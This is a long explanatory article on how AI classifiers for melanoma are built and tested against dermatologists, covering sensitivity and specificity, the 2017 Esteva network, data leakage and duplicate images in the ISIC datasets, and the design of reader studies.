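# Melanoma diagnosis by AI image classifiers: how they are tested against dermatologists and where they prove unreliable

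## Melanoma, dermoscopy and the measures of diagnostic accuracy

An AI image classifier for skin cancer is a program that takes a picture of a lesion (any spot that looks different from the skin around it) and returns a score for how likely the lesion is to be cancer. Many of these programs target melanoma, a skin cancer that is usually curable if found early and often fatal if found late. Interest grew after Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017), in *Dermatologist–level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, reported a classifier that performed on a par with at least 21 dermatologists on photographs of biopsied lesions. Companies have since brought classifiers into clinics and phone apps. Understanding what good test results on photographs mean for patients requires knowing how doctors diagnose melanoma without AI and how researchers count diagnostic mistakes.

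### Melanoma and the lesions it resembles

Melanoma starts in the melanocytes, the pigment-making cells in the lower part of the epidermis, the skin's outer layer. It makes up a small percentage of skin cancers but causes most skin cancer deaths, according to Cochrane's *How accurate is dermoscopy compared to visual inspection of the skin*, a 2018 review of 104 studies. There were an estimated 330,000 new cases and 59,000 deaths worldwide in 2022 (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Global patterns of melanoma, burden attributable to ultraviolet radiation exposure*).

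Survival depends heavily on how far the tumour has spread. In the United States, five-year survival after allowing for other causes of death is 100% while the melanoma remains where it started, 76% once it has reached nearby lymph nodes and 34% once it has spread to distant parts of the body. These figures come from SEER's *Statistics at a Glance*, which the National Cancer Institute compiles from cancer registries. Depth matters too, even before any spread. Among Italian men diagnosed between 2013 and 2017 who had survived the first year, five-year survival was 99.9% for tumours up to 1 mm thick and 69.4% for those thicker than 4 mm, according to *Trends in Survival and Cure Indicators* (2026). Such comparisons probably overstate the benefit of early detection somewhat, because slow-growing tumours stay thin for longer and so are more likely to be found while thin. The gap is still wide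 enough to explain why doctors worry so much about missing a small melanoma.

Small melanomas often look harmless. They are usually confused with the nevus (plural nevi), or ordinary mole, a benign growth of melanocytes, because some early melanomas lack the typical warning signs. Melanoma can also resemble a seborrheic keratosis, a benign growth of the epidermis that becomes common with age and may be flat or raised, skin-coloured, brown or black. Most seborrheic keratoses, but not all, are easy to recognise. Diep, Calame and Cohen (2021), in *Morphologic Mimickers of Seborrheic Keratoses*, cite a review of 9,204 pathology reports in which the doctor had listed seborrheic keratosis as a possible diagnosis; 61 of the lesions, or 0.66%, were melanomas. That rate applies only to biopsied lesions. Doctors leave most seborrheic keratoses alone, so nobody knows how many melanomas are mistaken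 for them.

### From a first look to the microscope

Diagnosis begins with the patient's history and a look at the skin with the naked eye. If a lesion seems doubtful, a trained doctor examines it by dermoscopy, using a handheld magnifier with its own light. The instrument reduces reflection from the skin's surface, using either a layer of liquid between lens and skin or polarised light. This reveals colours and structures in the epidermis and upper dermis. Liquid and polarised light bring out different structures, so the same mole can look different through two instruments.

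Doctors read the magnified image either by recognising its overall pattern or by scoring named features. The seven-point checklist, a scoring method, gives two points for each of three major signs, including an irregular pigment network and a blue-white veil, and one point for each of four minor signs, such as irregular dots. In the revised version of the checklist, a single point is enough to recommend removal. Venturi, Cedirian and colleagues (2025), in *Seborrheic Keratosis‐Like Melanoma*, applied it to 60 melanomas that doctors had first suspected of being seborrheic keratoses, and all scored at least one point. They looked only at confirmed melanomas, though, and an earlier study found dermoscopic signs of melanoma in just 82% of such cases.

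After dermoscopy, the doctor reassures the patient, arranges to look again in a few months, or takes a biopsy. For suspected melanoma, the recommended biopsy removes the whole lesion. A pathologist then examines the tissue under a microscope (histopathology) to make the final diagnosis and measure the melanoma's thickness, which guides further treatment. Most melanoma research uses histopathology as the reference standard, meaning the diagnosis a study treats as correct, although pathologists sometimes disagree.

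A doctor deciding whether to biopsy a lesion can miss a melanoma or remove a harmless lesion. Missing a melanoma delays surgery and gives the cancer time to spread, possibly fatally. Removing a harmless lesion means an unnecessary operation, which leaves a scar, causes the patient weeks of anxiety and takes up clinic time. Unnecessary removals are far more common, because doctors accept many of them to avoid missing a melanoma. In *Melanoma Clues Beyond Dermoscopic Patterns*, a 2025 study, doctors removed 338 lesions from the trunk on suspicion of melanoma. Pathologists confirmed 94 melanomas, just over half of them still within the epidermis, and found 227 nevi and 17 other lesions. Doctors therefore removed 3.6 lesions from the trunk for each melanoma, against 2.0 at the other body sites in the study. The ratio also varies with the referring doctor. *Impact of Patient's Age and Physician's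 Professional Background* (Schreieder, Zenderowski and colleagues, 2024) found that at a German university hospital, referrals from university dermatologists led to fewer removals per melanoma than referrals from office-based dermatologists or other doctors.

### Counting hits and misses

Researchers measure the two errors separately. Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that a doctor or a classifier flags as suspicious, and specificity is the share of harmless lesions that the doctor or classifier clears:

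sensitivity = melanomas flagged ÷ all melanomas

specificity = harmless lesions cleared ÷ all harmless lesions

A classifier gives each image a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose a decision threshold, the score at or above which a lesion counts as suspicious. Esteva and colleagues ran one of their tests on photographs of 33 melanomas and 97 nevi. The example that follows uses the same numbers of lesions to show what the threshold does, but its results are made up.

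Suppose that with the threshold at 0.5 the classifier correctly flags 26 of the 33 melanomas and wrongly flags 15 of the 97 nevi. Its sensitivity is 26/33, or 78.8%, and its specificity is 82/97, or 84.5%, because it clears the other 82 nevi. If doctors simply followed its output, seven patients would go home with a melanoma and 15 would have a harmless mole removed. If the threshold is lowered to 0.3, every lesion that was flagged before is still flagged, so the classifier keeps all its hits and false alarms and may add more of both.

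| Threshold | Melanomas flagged (of 33) | Nevi flagged (of 97) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26 | 15 | 78.8% | 84.5% | 81.7% |
| 0.3 | 31 | 34 | 93.9% | 64.9% | 79.4% |
| 0.1 | 33 | 60 | 100% | 38.1% | 69.1% |

Lowering the threshold one step finds five more melanomas but leads to 19 more unnecessary excisions. Lowering it a second step finds the last two melanomas and leads to another 26 unnecessary excisions. The classifier and its scores for each picture are the same in all three rows. Its sensitivity therefore means very little without its specificity, since any program would have perfect sensitivity at a threshold of zero.

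The last column of the table is the average of the two figures:

balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) ÷ 2

Researchers often prefer balanced accuracy to plain accuracy, the share of all lesions classified correctly, because harmless lesions usually outnumber melanomas. A program that labelled all 130 lesions harmless would be right 97 times, a plain accuracy of 74.6%, but would miss every melanoma. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing. However, balanced accuracy gives equal weight to both kinds of error, which patients and doctors do not. The threshold of 0.3 has a slightly lower balanced accuracy than 0.5, though many people would gladly accept 19 extra excisions to catch five more melanomas.

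To describe a classifier without choosing a threshold, researchers plot its sensitivity and specificity at every threshold, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 for a classifier that separates the two groups perfectly and 0.5 for one that guesses. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen nevus, with ties counting as half. The example has 33 × 97 = 3,201 such pairs. Plotting the three rows of the table, adding the end points where the classifier flags nothing and everything, and joining the points with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.87, so the melanoma ranks higher in roughly 2,790 of the pairs. The AUC does not show how the program will perform at the one threshold a clinic uses.

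Doctors use thresholds too, though they seldom write them down. One explicit threshold is the one-point rule of the seven-point checklist, for which Venturi and colleagues quote a sensitivity of 87.8% and a specificity of 74.5%. If the rule required three points, doctors would remove fewer nevi and miss more melanomas. A dermatologist who gives one yes-or-no answer per picture appears on the plot as a single point. If that point lies below a classifier's curve, the classifier has a threshold at which it would have found more of the melanomas while clearing just as many of the nevi.

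### How accurate dermatologists are

Sensitivity and specificity trade off against each other, so two ways of diagnosing are easiest to compare when one of these figures is held fixed. Cochrane reviewers estimated that, at a specificity of 80%, doctors who examine patients in person catch 92% of melanomas with dermoscopy and 76% with the naked eye alone. Among 1,000 suspicious lesions, 120 of them melanomas, they would find 110 melanomas with dermoscopy instead of 91, with 176 false alarms either way. At a sensitivity of 80%, dermoscopy would cut false alarms from 220 to 44. For doctors who see only dermoscopic images, estimated sensitivity was lower, at 81% for the same 80% specificity. That estimate comes from a different set of studies, so the patient's absence may not explain the whole gap, but the gap matters for any comparison in which dermatologists and a classifier judge stored images.

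The benefit of dermoscopy also depends on training. Kittler, Pehamberger and colleagues (2002), in *Diagnostic accuracy of dermoscopy*, pooled 27 studies and found that in inexperienced hands it was no better than the naked eye. The more recent figures of Chen, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Skin Cancer Diagnosis by Lesion, Physician, and Examination Type*, drawn from a review of 100 studies, show how large the differences between doctors remain when all of them have dermoscopy or dermoscopic images:

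| Doctors using dermoscopy | Sensitivity for melanoma | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced dermatologists | 85.7% | 81.3% |
| Inexperienced dermatologists | 78.0% | 69.5% |
| Primary care physicians | 49.5% | 91.3% |

The inexperienced dermatologists did worse on both measures. The primary care physicians correctly identified more of the harmless lesions than anyone else but missed half the melanomas, as one would expect of doctors who need strong evidence before they suspect cancer.

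A fair current estimate is that an experienced dermatologist using dermoscopy detects around 85% of melanomas and correctly identifies around 80% of harmless lesions as benign. Other reviews give noticeably different numbers. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies that enrolled patients first and recorded diagnoses as care went on, and found 78.6% sensitivity and 75.3% specificity for dermatologists. The individual studies differed widely. The lowest sensitivity was 41.8% and the highest 96.6%, while specificity was as low as 29.3% in one study and as high as 97.0% in another. Part of that spread comes from how diagnoses were counted. The 29.3% comes from a study in which the researchers treated a dermatologist's advice on whether to remove a lesion as the diagnosis, and in which surgeons removed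 every lesion, including many that turned out to be benign.

Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues compare their own, lower figures with the 87% sensitivity and 91% specificity that Vestergaard, Macaskill and colleagues (2008) reported in *Dermoscopy compared with naked eye examination for the diagnosis of primary melanoma*. The 2026 review attributes the difference largely to the spectrum effect, the tendency of a test's measured accuracy to change with the kind of patients and lesions in the sample. Earlier studies often included more obvious melanomas and straightforward benign lesions, while recent ones tend to include harder cases.

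Sensitivity and specificity change with the difficulty of the lesions, not with the proportion that are melanomas. Sensitivity is calculated only from the melanomas and specificity only from the harmless lesions, so doubling the number of melanomas in a sample changes neither figure as long as the new ones are as hard to spot as the old. If 100 plainly harmless moles, all scoring below 0.1, are added to the worked example, the classifier correctly classifies 182 of 197 nevi as harmless at the threshold of 0.5. Its specificity rises from 84.5% to 92.4% and its AUC from about 0.87 to about 0.94, although it is no better at telling a melanoma from a difficult mole.

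In real studies, samples with a higher share of melanomas tend to be harder to diagnose, because doctors have usually already screened out the obvious moles. That may be why Kittler and colleagues found that the accuracy of dermoscopy fell as the share of melanomas rose. The share ranged from 1% to 41% in the in-person studies that Cochrane reviewed, nearly all of which took place in specialist referral settings.

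Dermatologists' measured accuracy can be quite low when the lesions are difficult. In *Comparison of Ophthalmologists versus Dermatologists for the Diagnosis and Management* (2024), they had a sensitivity of 46.9% and a specificity of 79.7% on pigmented lesions around the eye, all difficult enough that doctors had already biopsied them to rule out cancer. The choice of readers can affect the result almost as much as the choice of lesions. Diao, Zhu and Tang (2026), in *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*, pooled largely the same studies as the 2026 review by Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues, and first calculated a sensitivity of 77.3% and a specificity of 79.3% for dermoscopy. When they kept only one main group of readers from each study, favouring experts over novices, sensitivity rose to 87.9% and specificity fell slightly to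 77.9%. A classifier with a sensitivity of 82% would exceed the dermatologists' sensitivity in the first calculation but not in the second.

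## How the 2017 Esteva classifier was built and tested

Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018), in *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*, trace computer programs for diagnosing moles back to 1994, when Binder and colleagues trained a neural network to tell melanomas from nevi. Before 2017, such programs usually learned from fewer than a thousand pictures, and many needed a person to choose which features of a lesion to measure. Esteva and colleagues instead took a general-purpose image-recognition network and trained it on about 127,000 pictures of skin, each labeled with a disease name, to predict that name from the pixels alone.

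### A network first trained on everyday objects

The 2017 Esteva classifier was a convolutional neural network (CNN), an image-recognition model that learns from labelled examples. A CNN takes in a picture as a grid of numbers for the amount of red, green and blue at each point. The first layer slides small filters across the grid, and each filter produces a high number wherever the picture matches its pattern, such as an edge or a change of colour. Later layers apply filters to the output of earlier ones, so they match larger and more complicated patterns. The final layer converts the result into a probability for each possible label, and the probabilities add up to 1.

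Training sets the numbers inside the filters. The training program compares the network's probabilities for a picture with the correct label, calculates how much each number contributed to the error, and adjusts all of them slightly to reduce it. A large network has millions of these numbers, so it needs more labelled pictures than medicine can usually supply.

Esteva and colleagues got around the shortage with transfer learning, in which a network is trained on one large task and then trained further on the task of interest. They started with Inception v3, a CNN designed at Google and already trained on about 1.28 million photographs of everyday things in 1,000 categories. For 93.33% of pictures, the correct category was among the network's five highest-scoring ones. The team replaced the final layer, which produced probabilities for the everyday categories, with a new one for skin diseases,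 and continued training on pictures of skin. They let every layer change but kept the adjustments small by using a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 0.001, which they divided by 16 after every 30 passes through the images.

Pretraining a network on everyday photographs is usually thought to work because filters for edges, colours and textures are useful on any photograph, including one of a mole. Esteva and colleagues call the procedure optimal for the amount of data they had, but they report no comparison with a network trained on skin images alone.

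They also enlarged their training set by altering the images. The training program rotated each image by a random angle between 0 and 359 degrees, cropped the largest upright rectangle that fit inside the result, and flipped it half of the time. With 360 angles, each flipped or unflipped, one photograph can yield 720 versions. Moles have no correct orientation, so these changes don't affect the diagnosis. But all 720 versions show the same lesion, so they add no information about what other melanomas look like.

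Researchers still build classifiers this way. Schmitz, Barbosa and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Pre-trained Convolutional Neural Networks for Melanoma Detection*, reviewed 27 studies, 24 of which used transfer learning, and then tested five networks themselves, including Inception v3. The bigger change since 2017 has been in pretraining. Some developers now use skin images at this stage to build foundation models, which are large models pretrained on very many images and then adapted to particular diagnostic tasks. One of these is PanDerm, according to *DermoGPT* (2026).

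### Sorting 2,032 diseases into 757 classes

The 129,450 skin pictures, only 3,374 of them dermoscopic, came from Stanford's medical centre and 18 online collections that clinicians maintain. Dermatologists had labelled the online pictures, often without a biopsy. In Stanford News' *Deep learning algorithm does as well as dermatologists in identifying skin cancer* (2017), Kuprel, one of the two lead authors, described the material as very messy, with labels in German, Arabic, Latin and other languages.

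Dermatologists arranged the 2,032 diseases in a tree, working from the bottom up. They grouped diseases that looked alike and called for similar care until every disease fell under one of three main branches: benign lesions, malignant lesions, and conditions that are not growths, such as inflammation.

The team then had to decide how finely to divide the tree for training. Many of the 2,032 diseases had too few images for a network to learn them separately, while a few broad classes such as "malignant" would each combine lesions that look nothing alike. The team used a short algorithm with one setting, a maximum class size of 1,000 images. The algorithm starts at the top of the tree and counts the images in a branch. If there are fewer than 1,000, the whole branch becomes one training class. Otherwise, the algorithm repeats the count for each smaller branch below it.

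In an invented example, the melanoma branch holds 1,400 images: 700 of lentigo melanoma, which grows on sun-damaged skin, 450 of acral lentiginous melanoma, which grows on palms, soles and nail beds, and 250 of amelanotic melanoma, which has little or no pigment. The branch is over the limit on class size, so each type becomes its own class. A branch with 300 images spread over six rare kinds of cyst is under the limit and stays a single class. The algorithm divided the real tree into 757 classes, with an average of about 170 training images each.

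A doctor has little use for 757 probabilities, so the team added them back together. The probability of any branch is the sum of the probabilities of the classes inside it. The following output for one dark spot is made up:

| Training class | Probability |
|---|---|
| Lentigo melanoma | 0.22 |
| Acral lentiginous melanoma | 0.14 |
| Amelanotic melanoma | 0.06 |
| Ordinary nevus | 0.30 |
| Blue nevus | 0.08 |
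| The other 752 classes together | 0.20 |

Melanoma is slightly more likely overall, with a probability of 0.22 + 0.14 + 0.06 = 0.42, than a nevus, with 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.38. But the single most likely class is the ordinary nevus, so a program that reported only its top class would classify the spot as harmless.

Every lesion in the melanoma tests against dermatologists was either a melanoma or a nevus, so Esteva and colleagues used only the classifier's probabilities for growths of melanocytes. They give no formula for this step. The natural one is to divide by the total of the remaining probabilities, which raises the spot's melanoma probability from 0.42 to 0.42 ÷ (0.42 + 0.38) = 0.525. With a decision threshold of 0.5, the spot would count as harmless before the adjustment and suspicious after it. The adjustment also relies on knowing that the lesion is a melanoma or a nevus, which a clinician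 does not know in advance. A dark spot on a real patient may be a seborrheic keratosis, and the melanoma tests did not include telling that apart from a melanoma.

The network sorted images into broad groups more accurately when the team trained it on the 757 fine classes and summed the probabilities afterwards than when they trained it directly on the broad groups. To compare the two methods, they divided the images into nine parts, trained on eight, measured accuracy on the ninth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set once (nine-fold cross-validation). Two dermatologists also sorted 180 of the images.

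| | Accuracy, three broad groups | Accuracy, nine groups |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the broad groups | 69.4% | 48.9% |
| Network trained on 757 classes | 72.1% | 55.4% |
| Dermatologist 1 | 65.6% | 53.3% |
| Dermatologist 2 | 66.0% | 55.0% |

When sorting lesions into nine groups, the network trained on broad labels did worse than both dermatologists, and the one trained on finer classes roughly equalled them. The network and the dermatologists made similar mistakes, often confusing melanomas with benign growths of melanocytes, and the dermatologists tended to call these lesions malignant. Esteva and colleagues consider these figures inconclusive because dermatologists had supplied the "correct" labels, which were not necessarily confirmed by biopsy. A firmer answer required biopsied lesions that had not been used in training.

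### Keeping one lesion out of both training and test images

That last condition is easy to break. Doctors often photograph a suspicious mole several times, from different angles or at different magnifications. If a researcher splits the images at random, three pictures of one melanoma may end up in the training set and a fourth in the test set. The network may then recognize the fourth picture by the outline of the lesion or a freckle beside it. Its diagnosis would be scored as correct even if it had learned nothing that would help with another patient's melanoma. Researchers call this leakage, because the training set contains information about the test images.

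Esteva and colleagues' dataset held several views of some lesions, and several similar lesions from some patients. They linked pairs of related pictures using the data that cameras store inside image files, information from the source collections, and a search for pictures that produced similar features in a CNN. They then put each group of linked pictures entirely in the training images or entirely in the validation images, even if some pictures in the group were linked only through others.

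The images for the final tests came from three collections of biopsied lesions, held by Stanford's hospital, the University of Edinburgh and the ISIC Archive. Esteva and colleagues state that no lesion in the test images also appears in the training or validation images. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the training images are not public.

How much leakage inflates a score depends on how alike the images are. Brain scans are an extreme case because each consists of many nearly identical slices through one head. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) reports that when Yağış and colleagues split each patient's slices at random between training and test images, accuracy at recognising Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease came out 29% to 55% too high. The effect seems to be much smaller for dermoscopic images. In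 *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis*, Pınar, Yağın and colleagues (2026) report one to three percentage points on the most widely used public dataset, but in many published comparisons the classifiers differ by only about that much.

### Duplicates in the public collections

Most later research on melanoma classifiers has used public images, and the ISIC Archive is their main source. ISIC, the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, dates from 2013 and shares skin images from clinics around the world. Tschandl and colleagues reported that in February 2018 its archive held 13,786 dermoscopic images, including 12,893 of nevi or melanomas. More recently, in *From Principles to Practice*, archive administrator Kurtansky counted 549,575 public images.

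To make the archive less lopsided, Tschandl and colleagues added a dataset called HAM10000 ("Human Against Machine with 10000 training images") in 2018. It contains 10,015 dermoscopic images that a university clinic in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland collected over 20 years. The images cover seven groups of diagnoses and include 1,113 images of melanomas and 6,705 of nevi. Histopathology confirmed 53.3% of the diagnoses. The others were based on expert agreement, the absence of change during follow-up, or confocal microscopy, which images living skin at close to the scale of single cells. HAM10000 was the most common dataset in the studies that Schmitz and colleagues reviewed.

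ISIC also runs contests, usually yearly, in which research groups train classifiers on one set of images and submit their diagnoses for another. Cassidy, Kendrick and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the ISIC image datasets*, examined the files from the 2016 to 2020 contests and found 13,976 identical copies across the training and test sets. They then cleaned the training sets by deleting copies of images that appeared elsewhere:

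| Contest year | Training images | Deleted as copies | Identical files in both training and test images of that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 900 | 826 | 3 |
| 2017 | 2,000 | 801 | 2 |
| 2018 | 10,015 | 10,015 | 0 |
| 2019 | 25,331 | 2,235 | 0 |
| 2020 | 33,126 | 433 | 0 |

The last column shows that researchers who trained and tested on a single year's images ran little risk from identical files; the danger comes from mixing years. The 2018 training images are HAM10000, and ISIC reused all of them in later contests, so Cassidy and colleagues deleted the whole set. They show one picture that appears in the training images for 2017 and 2019 and in the test images for 2016, so anyone who trained on the 2019 set and tested on the 2016 set would have used it for both. Of 35 prominent papers that Cassidy and colleagues surveyed, 22 combined several ISIC datasets, and only five of the 35 mentioned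 removing duplicates.

Their search was narrower than Esteva's. It found byte-for-byte identical files and shrunken copies identifiable by their names. It did not count two different photographs of one mole as duplicates, although a network can match those too. HAM10000 deliberately includes many such pairs because its creators thought varied views would help training. Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024) point out in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* that its 10,015 images show only 7,470 lesions. They examined DermaMNIST, a popular benchmark that other researchers had made from HAM10000, and found 641 lesions with pictures in both the training and the test images.

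When Abhishek and colleagues closed the leak by moving the affected pictures into the training set, the accuracy of one standard network rose from 75.4% to 84.7%, rather than falling as might be expected. Their correction also enlarged the training set, removed from the test set many of the lesions that doctors had photographed more than once, and made the pictures sharper, so the rise is weak evidence about the effect of leakage alone. When they trained the same network on the HAM10000 images and tested it on 1,511 separate images from the 2018 contest, its accuracy was only 68.5%.

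Careful researchers now split their images by lesion, as Pınar and colleagues did, or by patient, as in *DermoGPT*. Splitting by patient is stricter, since two moles on one person share the same skin and were often photographed with the same camera. Both methods can fail if the records are wrong. Abhishek and colleagues found 18 pairs of HAM10000 images that showed the same lesion under different lesion numbers. Esteva and colleagues linked images by comparing the pictures themselves as well as the records, which could in principle catch such pairs.

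### The tests against dermatologists

Esteva and colleagues tested the classifier in three comparisons, using images kept separate from the training set. The first used photographs of melanomas and nevi, and the second used dermoscopic images of the same kinds of lesion. The third used images of growths of keratinocytes, the cells that make up most of the epidermis. The classifier had to distinguish benign seborrheic keratoses from basal cell and squamous cell carcinomas, the most common skin cancers, and from some early or precancerous forms. All the lesions had been biopsied.

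Between 21 and 25 board-certified dermatologists took part in each test. For each image they decided, as they would in the clinic, whether to biopsy or treat the lesion or to reassure the patient. The team also ran the classifier alone on the larger sets of images from which the dermatologists' images came.

| Test | Images with readers | Dermatologists | Images without readers |
|---|---|---|---|
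| Melanoma, photographs | 130 (33 malignant, 97 benign) | 22 | 225 (58 malignant, 167 benign) |
| Melanoma, dermoscopy | 111 (71 malignant, 40 benign) | 21 | 1,010 (88 malignant, 922 benign) |
| Keratinocyte growths, photographs | 135 (65 malignant, 70 benign) | 25 | 707 (450 malignant, 257 benign) |

On each image set the dermatologists read, the classifier had an AUC of at least 0.91. Most of the dermatologists' points lay below its ROC curve, so at a suitable threshold it would have outperformed those dermatologists. Their average point also lay below the curve, but averaging can itself understate how well individual doctors perform. On the larger sets, the AUC changed by less than 0.03.

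The researchers also checked whether their choice of question had put the dermatologists at a disadvantage. A dermatologist might biopsy a lesion that is probably benign, to be safe, and the test would count that as a false alarm. So they also asked the dermatologists whether each lesion was malignant or benign, and the results were much the same. In both melanoma tests the classifier scored a little less than one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the dermatologists' results varied) above their average, and in the keratinocyte test a little more than one. Many individual dermatologists must therefore have come close to the classifier.

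The results are good evidence that a program working only from photographs can rank a melanoma as more suspicious than a nevus about as reliably as a dermatologist given the same photographs. That was a considerable advance in 2017. How far it applies to patients depends on which images the tests used.

### Few melanomas, chosen images

The photograph test, which comes closest to a first look at a mole, contained 33 melanomas, so each missed melanoma lowers the sensitivity by about three percentage points. If a classifier flagged 26 of the 33, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 62% to 89%, a range that includes both mediocre and excellent dermatologists. The larger sets, with 58 and 88 melanomas, allow somewhat more precise estimates, but no dermatologist read them in full.

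Esteva and colleagues defended the size of the larger test sets by citing the contest for which Inception v3 originally learned its 1,000 categories, where 50 to 100 test images per category are standard. That standard suits a contest better than a medical test. Chance errors in one category hardly affect a score averaged over 1,000 categories, but they matter much more in a melanoma test, where sensitivity depends entirely on one category.

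The share of melanomas was also unusually high in the dermoscopic images that the doctors judged, at 64%, against 9% in the larger set from which those images came. The paper describes a random selection of 140 images from each larger set, but a simple random draw of 140 from the 1,010 dermoscopic images would have included about 12 melanomas, and the final set has 71. The selection must have favoured melanomas in some way that the paper does not explain. The photographs, at 25% melanomas, match their larger set well and fall within the range that Cochrane found at specialist referral centres. The share is far lower in an ordinary clinic, where doctors also look at many plainly harmless moles. The tests therefore do not show how many false alarms the classifier would raise there for each melanoma it found.

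The tests used only lesions with biopsy results, so they also left out those that doctors had decided not to biopsy. Some of these would have been easy nevi, and including them would have raised the specificity of both the classifier and the doctors. Others may have been melanomas that nobody suspected. A second opinion would help most in those cases, but a study limited to biopsied lesions cannot show whether a classifier would catch them.

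The team also removed blurry and distant images from the validation and test sets, but kept them for training. A dermatologist who took no part in the tests and did not know the diagnoses then discarded images with too little detail for human readers. The network itself reduced every picture to 299 by 299 pixels, which was too small for the doctors to judge comfortably. Removing poor images was fair to the dermatologists, but it meant the classifier was not tested on the kind of pictures a hurried nurse or a worried patient might take, even though the team hoped to bring it to smartphones.

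The dermatologists worked without much of the information they normally use. In a clinic, a doctor can feel a lesion, ask whether it has grown or bled, and compare it with the patient's other moles, since a melanoma often looks different from them. Esteva and colleagues acknowledged that diagnosis draws on such context and limited their claim to image-based classification. Cochrane estimated higher sensitivity for doctors who examine patients in person than for doctors who see only dermoscopic images, which gives a rough idea of how much this context might help. A classifier that matches dermatologists on images may therefore still do worse than they do in the clinic.

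Esteva and colleagues wrote that further research was "necessary to evaluate performance in a real-world, clinical setting" and should cover the full range of lesions that doctors see in practice. Swetter, a dermatologist and co-author, told Stanford News that the classifier needed rigorous prospective validation before doctors or patients used it.

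## Reader studies: classifiers and dermatologists judging the same images

Researchers were slow to run the prospective studies that Swetter asked for. For several years after 2017, most of them repeated the format of Esteva's tests, the reader study, in which doctors and a classifier diagnose the same stored images and researchers compare both sets of diagnoses with the reference standard. Reader studies are quick because nobody has to wait for patients, and hundreds of doctors can judge the same melanoma. But researchers make several choices before any doctor sees an image, and those choices can determine whether the doctors or the classifier scores higher.

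### Choosing the images, the readers and the question

Brinker, Hekler and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing artificial intelligence algorithms to 157 German dermatologists*, built a public test so that developers could compare their classifiers with the same large group of dermatologists. They drew 80 nevi and 20 melanomas at random from the dermoscopic images in the ISIC Archive and added 100 ordinary photographs, also 80 nevi and 20 melanomas, from another public collection. For each image, dermatologists at 12 German university hospitals decided whether to biopsy or treat the lesion or to reassure the patient.

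The dermatologists did better on the photographs, where 145 of them flagged 89.4% of the melanomas and cleared 64.4% of the nevi. The 157 who read the dermoscopic images flagged 74.1% and cleared 60.0%. Dermoscopy probably did not cause the difference, since that would contradict the studies that Cochrane reviewed. Brinker and colleagues attributed it to the choice of images. Doctors had biopsied 29 of the 80 nevi in the dermoscopic set, presumably because those moles looked suspicious, whereas experts had declared every nevus in the photographs benign without a biopsy. A classifier's score on one set of images is therefore a poor guide to how it compares with doctors who read another set.

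Single images also affect the results a lot in a set this small. All 157 dermatologists chose to biopsy two of the melanomas in the dermoscopic set, but only 30 chose to biopsy the hardest one, and 156 chose to biopsy one harmless nevus.

Readers described as dermatologists can differ widely in experience. Of the 157, 56% were still in specialist training, and only three were chief physicians. They answered an anonymous online questionnaire without seeing a patient, and some did not take it seriously. Brinker and colleagues discarded 35 of the 337 questionnaires across the two image sets, two of them because the respondent had given the same answer to all 100 images.

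Telling readers the proportion of melanomas can also affect their judgments. A doctor who expects one lesion in two to be a melanoma has reason to flag more lesions than one who expects one in a hundred. In one study, Brinker and colleagues did not disclose the proportion. In a different study of 804 biopsied lesions, *Deep neural networks are superior to dermatologists* (2019), they told the readers that half were melanomas. These readers flagged 67.2% of the melanomas and cleared 62.2% of the nevi, so they were no more inclined to suspect melanoma than the readers who had not been told the proportion. However, the two studies used different lesions, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of disclosing the proportion.

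The last choice is what to ask the readers. Esteva and colleagues asked both whether to biopsy the lesion and whether it was malignant or benign. Some researchers instead ask readers to pick one disease from a list. Performance on these questions can differ enough to change the ranking of doctors and classifiers.

### Setting one point against a whole curve

The simplest way to compare dermatologists with a classifier's ROC curve is to count how many of their individual points lie below it, as Esteva and colleagues did. This doesn't require averaging the dermatologists' results.

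Classifiers and dermatologists are hard to rank when one has higher sensitivity and the other has higher specificity. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (2024) reports that a classifier tested by Ferris and colleagues had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 42.5%, while board-certified dermatologists had 64.7% and 65.4%. The classifier flagged lesions at a much lower threshold, which makes it preferable for avoiding missed melanomas but not for avoiding unnecessary surgery.

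Researchers often avoid this by averaging the doctors' sensitivities and specificities separately, then adjusting the classifier's threshold until it matches the average doctor on one of the two. They report the difference on the other as the main result. But comparing a classifier with the average doctor is misleading, as an example with invented readers shows.

Suppose two dermatologists are exactly as good as the classifier in the earlier worked example at telling its 33 melanomas from its 97 nevi, and differ only in how readily they biopsy. Dr A, who biopsies less readily, gets the classifier's result at a threshold of 0.5, while Dr B gets its result at 0.1. Both results lie on the classifier's ROC curve.

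| | Melanomas flagged (of 33) | Nevi flagged (of 97) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr A | 26 | 15 | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Dr B | 33 | 60 | 100% | 38.1% |
| Average of Dr A and Dr B | 29.5 | 37.5 | 89.4% | 61.3% |
| Classifier at 0.3 | 31 | 34 | 93.9% | 64.9% |

On average, the two dermatologists find fewer melanomas than the classifier does at a threshold of 0.3, and they raise more false alarms. A paper that plotted this average would report that the classifier beat the dermatologists, although neither of them is any worse than the classifier. The ROC curve of a useful test bulges towards the corner where sensitivity and specificity are both 100%, so the average of two points on the curve falls below it. The more the doctors differ in caution, the further below the curve their average falls. The classifier isn't affected because its results aren't averaged over several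 thresholds.

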